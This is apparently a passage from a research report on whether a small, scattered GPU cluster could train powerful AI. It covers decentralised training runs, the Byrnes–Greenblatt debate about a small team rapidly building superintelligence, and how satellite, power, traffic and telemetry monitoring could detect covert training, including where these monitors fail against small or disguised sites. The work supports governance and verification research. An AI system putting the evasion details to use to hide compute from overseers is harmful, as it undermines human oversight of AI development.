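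The same measurements help check the 40% utilisation, the least certain number in the reference cluster's budget. INTELLECT-1's chips reached 43% of their peak speed without any exchange, 41% across the United States and 36% across the world. These were H100s run by specialists, so a small group with A100s might do worse, but 40% no longer looks optimistic for scattered nodes.

The model was about as good as expected for its size and training text. Jaghouar and colleagues measured its score as 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's LLaMA-7B, trained on as much text in a data centre, scored 35.1%, and the larger LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%.

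*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind with published results. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo. Anybody with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system paid those who did. Because strangers might send useless contributions, the organisers' software tested samples of them for whether they improved the model's predictions. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but only about 17 did in an average round.

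Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU against Llama 2's 65.6%, but did worse on some other tests, such as one of everyday common sense, where it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. The web text available for training improved a great deal between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that scattered training is more efficient. It suggests that any harm from scattering the nodes was small enough to be masked by other differences between the models.

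The table estimates each run's compute from its parameters and tokens, using the formula for pretraining.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Same compute on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0e22 | 5.5 months |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | 2.2 years |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 3.7 years |
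| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 | 10 weeks |

Training Covenant-72B took about one and a half times as much compute as training GPT-3, and a thousandth as much as training Grok 4. The reference cluster would need nearly four years to do the same work. Covenant-72B's participants finished far sooner because the 17 or so active in an average round had about 135 B200s between them. A B200 is roughly seven times as fast as an A100, so those chips were equivalent to about 30 reference clusters.

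Lidin and colleagues report that in each round the nodes computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of their time computing. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds of at most 110 Mb/s for sending and 500 Mb/s for receiving. At their compression settings, one node's update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mb/s would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates from 19 other nodes at 500 Mb/s would take another ten minutes. At those speeds, the nodes would have spent about 62% of their time computing. Perhaps the links were faster than stated. The run worked, but the 94.5% figure is not a reliable guide to what ordinary broadband would give.

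Finishing a run is also easier than getting a good model out of it. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but it scored only 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, when Lidin and colleagues tested a saved version from the first run. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% under the same conditions. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training at this scale over the internet is possible, and says the company will now concentrate on performance. A poor training recipe, rather than slow links, could explain the low score.

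BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain company, describes plans to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. It is unclear whether the run took place.

Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, is a smaller model, but it was trained under conditions closer to those a group with modest hardware would face. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that people contributed 330 nodes over 40 days, most of them consumer graphics cards on internet connections. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 data centre with the same computing power would have. The finished model predicted text nearly as well as one trained centrally for comparison.

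Reinforcement learning needs even less contact between nodes. Much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which separate machines can do without exchanging corrections. They only need a fairly recent copy of the model and a way to send back their attempts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model this way over an open worldwide network. That model would take up 64 GB when running, so it would fit on a single A100.

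### What each extra node costs

Splitting a fixed amount of training among more nodes usually makes the model slightly worse, because each node processes less of the text before sharing its updates. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* by training models of the same size on the same amount of text with different numbers of nodes, which exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with ordinary data-parallel training.

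| Parameters | Two nodes | Four nodes | Eight nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Training this way reduces performance less for larger models, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With two nodes, larger models performed slightly better than with ordinary training, because the outer update improves training a little.

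According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, about 6% more compute would make up for a 0.3% higher loss, and about 26% more would make up for the 1.1% higher loss seen with eight nodes at 2.4 billion parameters. Training on four nodes therefore takes little extra compute, but training on dozens might take much more. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from eight nodes to 64, each doing as many steps as before, used eight times the compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

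The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for the reference cluster's 20-billion-parameter model. With Covenant-72B's settings, a node of eight A100s would take about 24 minutes for 30 steps. Sending its compressed update at 100 Mb/s and receiving three others would take about three more minutes. The cluster would therefore compute for about 89% of the time, and the four-way split would reduce effective training by a further 6%. In a year, the cluster would do the equivalent of about 1.1e23 FLOP of ordinary training, instead of 1.3e23.

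That estimate relies on a penalty measured on models of up to 10 billion parameters, and it assumes that the group runs everything competently. Even so, the group seems to lose a couple of months out of a year by scattering its chips. A slow link holds up old chips less than faster ones, because old chips take longer to finish each step.

### Old and mixed chips

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) tested old hardware, which the runs on data-centre chips did not. In *SWARM Parallelism*, they trained a language model on 400 rented T4s, slow, low-power Nvidia chips from 2018 with 16 GB of memory each. The provider could take back any chip at any moment, and their links ran at under 200 Mb/s. Over about four weeks, the model improved at about the same rate per step as one trained by ordinary methods on 128 A100s.

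A T4 doesn't have enough memory to train a large model alone, so the researchers used pipeline parallelism. Each chip held only some of the model's layers and passed its results to a chip holding the next ones. The software sent more work to faster chips and bypassed any that had dropped out. Pluralis-8B similarly split its model into seven parts.

Chips in a pipeline must communicate constantly, not just once every 20 minutes. This is less of a problem for larger models, because doubling a layer's width requires about four times as much computing per token but only twice as much data to be sent. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with V100s on 500 Mb/s links. The chips were busy 18% of the time with layers the size of BERT's, and 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's. The latter figure fell to 60% when messages took a tenth of a second to make a round trip.

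Their main model also reduced communication by sharing the same parameters across many of its layers. It therefore had only a billion parameters, though it needed as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion. The next table compares results with and without this sharing. Speed is in text samples per second, and the ideal is the speed with a perfect network.

| Chips | Speed with shared layers | Share of ideal | Speed with ordinary layers | Share of ideal |
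|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 T4s | 17.6 | 92% | 8.8 | 46% |
| 56 A100s | 16.9 | 66% | 8.0 | 32% |
| Both together | 27.3 | not measured | 13.4 | not measured |

Mixing chips worked, and the two sets of chips together did about 80% of the work they had done separately. But with ordinary layers, the A100s ran at only a third of their ideal speed. A team whose model fits in one node would do much better to keep a whole copy on each node and synchronize them occasionally.

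When nodes with mixed hardware each keep a whole copy of the model, fast nodes have to wait for slow ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google let each node keep training while a central program collected whatever updates were ready. They tested this on two types of Google's AI chips, with the slowest nodes 18% behind the fastest and some extra variation added on purpose. When nodes waited for each other, 84% of the available time went into useful work and the average score on text tests was 54.4. Without waiting, all of the time went into useful work and the average score was 55.3.

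When the central program applied each update as soon as it arrived, however, the text score fell to 51.4 and the score on tests with pictures fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short pause to let other updates catch up fixed both problems. An 18% gap is also small compared with the gap between a T4 and an A100. Avraham and colleagues tested larger speed differences on a model with a billion parameters, and training still worked when some nodes were ten times as fast as others.

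Memory is the strictest limit on older chips. If every node keeps a complete copy of the model, the node with the least memory limits the model's size. Training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1,150 GB, and a node of the reference cluster has 640 GB, so the group couldn't repeat Covenant-72B this way even if it waited four years. DiLoCo adds little to the problem, because a node can keep the extra copy needed for the outer update in the server's ordinary memory, as INTELLECT-1 showed. The group could train a larger model by splitting its layers between sites, but it would then face the losses that the A100s had in the pipeline experiments.

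Older chips also lack hardware for newer number formats. The A100 has none for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the H100 introduced and runs at up to twice the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic to train DeepSeek-V3. The figure of 1.3e23 FLOP a year already assumes 16-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't need to be lowered, but the group would miss the speedup available on newer chips. The T4 also lacks bfloat16, the 16-bit format most developers now prefer because it can represent very large and very small values.

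Breakdowns matter less for a small cluster than for a large one. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 32 chips would have one interruption about every two months. Used chips might well fail more often, but at one failure per chip per year, the cluster would still average 11 days between failures.

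With only four nodes, a failure at one site removes a quarter of the computing power. INTELLECT-1 coped with nodes leaving one at a time, but when four out of 12 dropped out together, its organisers restarted from a saved copy of the model. Saving a copy took a minute, so a group that saved regularly would lose little work. It would then have to repair the failed node or carry on with three.

Electricity isn't much of an obstacle at this size. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 32 of them draw about 13 kilowatts, and servers and cooling might double that. Running at 25 kilowatts for a year uses about 220,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $33,000 at 15 cents each. An H100 does the same work with a little over half the electricity. That would save a company with 100,000 chips a lot of money, but it would save this group perhaps $15,000 a year.

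### Whether a different kind of learner would tolerate slow links

All these runs trained ordinary language models, and nobody knows whether a method that learns as efficiently as a brain could also be trained this way. Theory is little help, because Charles and colleagues acknowledge that treating the average difference as a correction is "not completely grounded theoretically", even for the models they tested. The correction works in practice for networks that learn in very small steps from an enormous amount of text.

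Douillard and colleagues found that the nodes don't need to see the same sort of text. They sorted their training text by content and gave each node a different kind, and the final model was about as good as when they shuffled all the text together. This is the nearest thing to evidence that separate learners can pool what they have experienced.

Copies of a fast learner might be harder to merge. If only one of four nodes has training text that contains a new word, averaging shrinks the resulting parameter change to a quarter of its size. Ordinary training can tolerate this because common words appear in every node's text and rarer words recur. A system that learned a word from a few examples would have far less repetition to make up for the shrinkage. The group might have to share the experiences instead of the parameter changes. For text, this would take hardly any bandwidth, but every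 node would have to learn from everything, so the work would no longer be divided.

At one extreme, the unknown method might resemble an ensemble of separately trained models, which don't need to exchange data during training. Even a very poor internet connection would then be enough.

The other extreme is a single brain-like system split between sites. Byrnes estimates that if a brain were cut into 400 cubes, 1e10 to 1e11 signals per second would pass between chips. Even at one bit per signal, that is 10 to 100 gigabits per second. Cutting the system into four pieces instead of 400 would reduce the traffic considerably, but running it 40 times as fast as a person, to finish in six months, would increase it again.

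More bandwidth wouldn't fix the delay between sites. At 40 times human speed, a thought that takes a person 0.3 seconds would have to finish in 7.5 milliseconds, but an internet round trip to a distant site typically takes tens of milliseconds. If parts of the system had to respond to one another within a single thought, the group would have to keep all its chips in one place or accept much slower learning.

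## The dispute over whether a small team would find the method first

Old chips and slow links would matter much less if somebody knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as the brain does. Steven Byrnes expects a small group to work this out. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), published in June 2025, defends a scenario that was once common in discussions of AI safety but that most researchers in the field now dismiss. In this scenario, a few people with little hardware build a "brain in a box in a basement", which goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability before the rest of the world notices.

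The most detailed criticism in the replies to the post came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He accepts that something better than today's language models may turn up, but doubts that it would arrive suddenly and on a handful of chips.

Byrnes claims that a small group will find the method first. He also claims that once the method is known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a system with it, which is why he expects little from regulation. If training takes very little computing, this second claim follows almost directly, but the first doesn't, because a company with 700,000 chips could also find a method that needs little computing.

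### The cortex as proof that the method exists

Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million copies of one small circuit, which begin with more or less random connections and then learn. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack.

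Some readers doubted that the cortex is so different from a language model. One cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI and thinks machine learning has already reproduced many of the cortex's secrets. The same reader noted that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the Transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that these designs might all be stuck because of something they have in common.

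A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does and that AI models have no counterpart to the deeper structures. If so, the missing piece might be an addition to a language model, and the companies with the best language models would have a head start.

The brain proves that a far more data-efficient learner is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the method is simple. A 750 MB genome has room for many separate tricks, and one reader asked why there shouldn't be 20, each hard to find.

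### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes answers an objection much like Cotra's, that somebody would already have found a method this cheap and valuable. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies, but offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, because the proof could still turn out to be short.

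Byrnes's own estimate of the computing required makes the objection harder to answer. His yardstick is the RTX 4090, a gaming card about as fast as the eight-chip machine on which Google trained the first Transformers in 2017. If that much computing power is enough, many university groups have had the hardware for years.

The delay is easier to explain if the method needs more compute. One reader put a human lifetime of learning at roughly 3e23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. On that estimate, researchers can only now afford repeated experiments at the scale of a lifetime. But 3e23 FLOP would take the reference cluster more than two years, so a method that needs that much compute would also be much less accessible to a small group.

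Byrnes guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away. A sceptical reader saw no good reason to expect it within ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without success. Published work on data efficiency doesn't yet suggest that anyone is close. The q0 system cut the text needed 13-fold through better ways of training Transformers, but it still used the usual learning method.

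### Estimates of the computing required

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming card could train a human-level system from scratch, though it might take many months. He puts the training compute at a thousandth or less of what language models used in 2022, meaning GPT-4. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which are equivalent to the reference cluster, and to finish a run in a couple of weeks. His scenario is therefore very close to the one considered here.

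The table converts these guesses into time on the cluster. It also includes the 2023 Metaculus median estimate of the speed needed to run a human-level system, 3e17 FLOP/s. The training figure for that estimate is based on 20 years of experience at that speed.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute in FLOP | Time on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: two weeks on ten H100s | 5e21 | 2 weeks |
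| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4's compute | 2e22 | 8 weeks |
| A reader's estimate of a human lifetime | 3e23 | 2.3 years |
| Metaculus median, 2023, for 20 years | 1.9e26 | about 1,450 years |

The highest figure is almost 40,000 times the lowest. Byrnes's two-week run is optimistic even compared with the brain estimates. Spread over 20 years of experience, 5e21 FLOP comes to 8e12 FLOP/s, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The system would also have to get through those years about 500 times as fast as a person does. Byrnes assumes a speedup of at least 100, partly from many copies learning at once and partly from avoiding the ways people waste time. At a speedup of 100, the run would take about ten weeks, which is still quick, but nobody has shown that copies of such a learner could pool what they learn.

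### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes's most unusual prediction is that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will turn it into a superintelligence. A superintelligence is a system that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years, though he expects this last stretch to take two years at most. By his reading, *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, has the same stretch taking millions of person-years.

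He reasons that language models become useful early because they imitate what people have written, but that it is unclear how to get them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the difficulty would come before the system could do anything that language models can't. After that, he sees no obstacle that would stop it at the human level.

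Greenblatt answered with figures for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of that program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat better than the best. Progress would look slower in a fair comparison, which would match the size of the program to the available compute. The final program was larger and trained for much longer. Allowing for this, he estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

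If the same held for Byrnes's system, a cluster that trained the equivalent of a skilled person in two weeks would need between one and 12 years to train the superhuman version. The data centre at New Carlisle could in principle do 12 years of that cluster's work in under two hours. Go is a poor model for learning in general, since its rules are fixed and the program gets unlimited practice. But Byrnes brought up the comparison himself, and on these figures, whoever has more chips has the advantage.

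Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to develop. In a note added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models needed a long series of improvements largely because they depend on data and compute, so a brain-like system wouldn't need a similar series. This builds on his February estimate that the core learning method had progressed little. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes leaves out too much. The reader also counts reinforcement learning and other training after the guessing game as efficiency gains, because they let a much smaller model match a larger one trained without them. If that is right, the history of language models includes several big steps that came years apart, which fits Greenblatt's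 account better.

The 0 to 30 person-years also cover only the work after the new method is already doing something impressive, and Byrnes stresses that getting that far would be hard. He doesn't estimate how much work it would take, but says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the cortex's algorithm without success. A small group that wants to be first has to do this earlier work too.

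### Whether early versions would favour the large laboratories

Greenblatt expects the first working version of any new method to be crude. It might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already being better than people at some specific tasks. Byrnes's upper limit for the brain gives a lifetime compute of 6.3e22 FLOP, so the crude version would take 6.3e25 FLOP. The reference cluster would need about 480 years to train it. A large laboratory could train it straight away, since xAI is estimated to have used eight times as much compute for Grok 4.

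The small group would have to wait until better methods cut the computing requirement 1,000-fold. That would take three years if the requirement fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for language models, and more than six years if it fell threefold a year. Meanwhile, the laboratory would have a system that could help improve the method. Greenblatt expects somebody with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

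Byrnes answered that researchers will make the method efficient early, while they are still working with toy models, and that some are already doing so. He also argued that a version with important parts missing wouldn't do anything that language models can't do more cheaply. It would therefore attract little money or attention, and no company would devote a record-size training run to it.

The second answer depends on whether an incomplete brain-like method is useful. One reader argued that it must be, since evolution works by small steps and keeps only changes that help, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Another pointed out that people copying the brain might not add the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might have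 nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both points seem right, and they leave the question open.

The record of past improvements supports Greenblatt's view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in language models since 2012 came from changes that help more as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting compute would fail, but as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future. Byrnes would say that none of this applies to a different kind of learner. He may be right, but he then has no past record to cite as evidence.

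Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether to combine the new method with imitation. Greenblatt thinks companies could take an early brain-like design, add 1e26 FLOP of imitation on the best available text, and get useful results well before the design worked without imitation. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words wouldn't help her. Greenblatt replied that people learn a lot by copying others. If he is right, the laboratories have another advantage, because the reference cluster would need about 800 years for that much imitation. A small group could narrow this gap, but not close it, by starting from an open-weight model.

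### AlexNet and the Transformer

The two most important methods in modern AI both started on hardware that a small group could afford. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained AlexNet in 2012 on two gaming cards with 3 GB of memory each. Training took five to six days and used roughly 5e17 FLOP, which the reference cluster could do in about two minutes. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field switched to neural networks as a result.

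In 2017, Google's researchers trained the largest of the original Transformers in three and a half days on eight P100 chips. The training used about 2.3e19 FLOP, which would take the cluster an hour and a half. The model set a record for translating English into German.

These cases support Byrnes's point that a few chips can be enough to show that a method is better, but they give less support to his other points. AlexNet's main ingredients were decades old, but gaming cards had become faster and other researchers had assembled a larger collection of labelled pictures. The Transformer came from one of the richest companies in the world, whose researchers trained many other models while developing it.

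Neither small version was close to human-level learning. AlexNet sorted pictures into categories, and the first Transformer translated sentences. The Transformer is important today because of what larger organisations did with it. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 14,000 times as much compute. Google had published the design, so anyone was free to do this, but only a few organisations could pay for it. A brain-like method would be an exception only if it needed no such scaling up, and people disagree about whether it would need it.

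These precedents are also a biased sample. People remember the two small experiments that changed the field but not the thousands that led nowhere, so these successes are weak evidence of any particular group's odds.

### What the search costs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went into the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments, basic research, and text generated for training. The split is approximate, based on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and Epoch AI's own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that experiments take the larger share at other laboratories too.

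If the small group divided its computing in the same way, the final run would get about 1.3e22 FLOP a year, or five weeks of the cluster's time. That would be enough for Byrnes's two-week run but not the eight-week one. A lifetime of learning at his upper limit for the brain would take six months by itself, or nearly five years with the experiments included.

The group might manage with a smaller share of its computing power for experiments than OpenAI uses. OpenAI's researchers run large experiments partly to learn how a method behaves in very large runs, which a group looking for a method that works on 32 chips doesn't need to know. The group could instead test ideas on about as much text as a child encounters. These tests need so little computing that it could run hundreds of them, though nobody knows whether tests that small would lead the group to the right idea.

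At the reader's price of $200,000 for 3e23 FLOP, the cluster's yearly output is worth about $87,000. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost more than 50,000 times as much, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* projects about $9 billion for 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, little of that money goes to brain-like methods, which is the best reason to think that a small group could find the method first. If a laboratory took up the same idea, it could try more in a day than the group could in a year.

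Epoch AI also points out that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. This supports Byrnes's claim that tens of thousands could follow, but it counts against a small group being first, because whoever is first has to pay for the search.

### Whether language-model agents would find it

Many of Byrnes's critics expect AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to find the method. Byrnes expects them to be useful like programming tools and search engines. He adds that it would hardly matter if he were wrong, because he is concerned with what happens after somebody or something finds the method.

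A laboratory can run far more AI agents than the small group can, and it can use its best ones before releasing them. The group can rent agents or run an open-weight model, so it would share in the progress, but research that needs many agents also needs many chips, which the group doesn't have.

Agents have improved quickly since Byrnes wrote the post, and by early 2026 they were doing programming jobs that take people hours. Byrnes conceded then that language models had become more capable than he would have guessed. He still thought they couldn't found new fields of knowledge and keep building on them, as people did over thousands of years, because that requires continually updating the model's parameters with knowledge that is new and correct. Greenblatt is less sure. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, he puts the chance that it is basically a scaled-up language model at about 65%,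 and says he could imagine revising that to anywhere from 30% to 90%.

### How much weight these judgements bear

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He assumes that governments or others aren't holding the larger groups back. He would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree with him. Byrnes gives no comparable probability, though he calls a sudden arrival of this kind his central expectation.

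Few observations bear on whether a small team would find the method first. One that Greenblatt cites is the enormous investment in AI. If progress is gradual, early systems should be worth a lot of money, while the basement scenario gives no reason to expect this or the opposite. He counts the investment as a two-to-one update in favour of gradual progress. Someone who was 50% confident in the basement scenario should drop to 33%, but someone who was 90% confident should drop only to 82%.

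Both men acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. Greenblatt says his 3% might not survive further reflection, and Byrnes follows his forecast of 5 to 25 years with "But who knows!" Byrnes doesn't defend his compute estimate in the post, but refers readers to his 2023 analysis of the brain. There is no set of similar past events to check either man's numbers against, and the people who join such a discussion aren't a random sample of experts. Their exchange is more useful for showing where they disagree, which is mostly over whether a crude version of the method would be worth scaling up, than for estimating the odds of the outcome.

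The 3% also covers a narrower outcome than human-level learning, because it requires superintelligence and a jump that takes less than two weeks. A small group that reached human-level learning over a year or two, and got no further, wouldn't count. By Greenblatt's own reasoning, the chance that a small group reaches human-level learning at all can't be lower than 3%, but he hasn't said how much higher it might be.

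## Signals a small cluster gives off and how well they can be read

A group that found such a method would still have to run it on machines that use electricity, give off heat and exchange data. The reference cluster draws 20 to 25 kilowatts, including about 13 for the chips. Each of its four sites draws five or six kilowatts, which is slightly less than a home charger for an electric car, but the sites run day and night. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing equipment at one Nebraska data centre at 237 megawatts, roughly 10,000 times the draw of the whole cluster.

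Observers mostly use satellite images and electricity records to find a site that nobody has told them about. Once they know of a site, they need a meter on its power line or readings from its chips to tell whether the chips are training a model. The most impressive results of 2026 concern known sites, so observers would have to find a secret cluster before they could apply any of those results to it.

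### What shows from outside

Analysts who search for data centres look mainly for cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says it starts from news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then studies permits and company documents. Its *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* explains that large sites need massive chillers, which are hard to miss from above. The method works less well for smaller sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that sites under 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported. A 100-megawatt site draws about 4,000 times as much power as the cluster.

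In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to estimate how small a cluster must be before each outside signal fades. For satellite images, they used a program by Joshua Clymer that detects data centres. It detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

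The first three rows of the table below summarise their findings. The last row extends their reasoning to the reference cluster, as if all its chips were in one place.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Cooling visible from above | Other users with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and large mining sites |
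| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hotels, hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |
| 10 | 20–25 kW | Nothing distinctive | Even more |

Infrared images have the same problem with size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes over the day, because the chips and cooling run constantly. It adds that satellites probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared particularly promising, but it is discussing large computing facilities. One site of the reference cluster gives off about as much heat as three or four portable electric heaters. *Verifying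 International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining aerial and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, but inspectors would need some other reason to suspect a building.

Electricity records might work slightly better, because utilities have records for every customer. Most businesses use much more power by day than by night, whereas a computing site's load is nearly flat. Each site of the reference cluster would use about 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly five times as much as an average American home. That would stand out in a house if the utility checked, but not in a workshop, a restaurant or an office with its own server room. Wasil and colleagues also warn that coarse energy readings may reveal only large violations.

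Sensors can pick up noise and vibration from fans and compressors only at short range. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search for clusters.

### Traffic between the sites

When nodes train a model together, the heaviest traffic runs between them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume a single site, point out that this traffic normally stays inside the building, so an outsider sees only occasional downloads and uploads. The reference cluster is spread over four sites, so its updates have to cross the public internet, where the companies that carry them could in principle observe the traffic pattern.

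By the earlier estimate for low-communication training, with a 20-billion-parameter model, each site would send and receive a total of about 2.2 GB roughly every 27 minutes, or about 117 GB a day. That is less than a single ultra-high-definition film stream would use if it ran around the clock, so an observer would have to notice the timing and that the same four addresses keep exchanging data. Backup services and shared company drives also produce regular transfers between fixed addresses. We know of no published test of how reliably an internet provider could pick out a training run this small.

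### Why training leaves a trace

Running a model takes only a forward pass, in which the chip calculates a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, and an update, which makes the change. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations in the formula for training compute, so training takes about three times as much energy as running the model for the same number of tokens.

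Total energy use alone doesn't reveal training, because running a model for three times as many tokens uses a similar amount. The pattern of power use over time is more informative. During training, a chip draws more power in the two passes than in the update, when it mostly waits for its memory. If it has to swap corrections with other chips, it also draws less while it waits for them. In large runs, this cycle repeats about once a second for weeks.

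Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work, they built software to tell apart training a model, running one and non-AI computing. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. The update step was the most recognisable part of training. Such a probe doesn't depend on anything the operator reports, but somebody has to get to the machine and attach it.

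A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building is easier to install, but it mixes the chip's signal with everything else in the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows the rhythm of training in such readings. The rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so the program uses a sonar method for following a tone as its pitch drifts. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Deliberate disguise could defeat most five-minute checks, but with a full day of readings the program still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

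All those readings came from a simulation, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real site with many chips. Other machinery with a similar rhythm triggers false detections. Ordinary electricity meters typically record one total every 15 to 60 minutes, which is too infrequent for the method to work.

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip does than how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured A100s, the chips in the reference cluster, and concluded that power draw alone only weakly limits estimates of the amount of computing, because the energy needed for an operation varies so much.

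### The chip's own readings

Every recent Nvidia chip measures its own condition, and any program on the machine can read the results without slowing it down. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether these readings, called telemetry, are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine of them once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are (two readings)
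- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent to and received from the rest of the computer

None of these signals contains the model, its training text or its answers, so a cloud customer or a company could accept the monitoring without giving away secrets.

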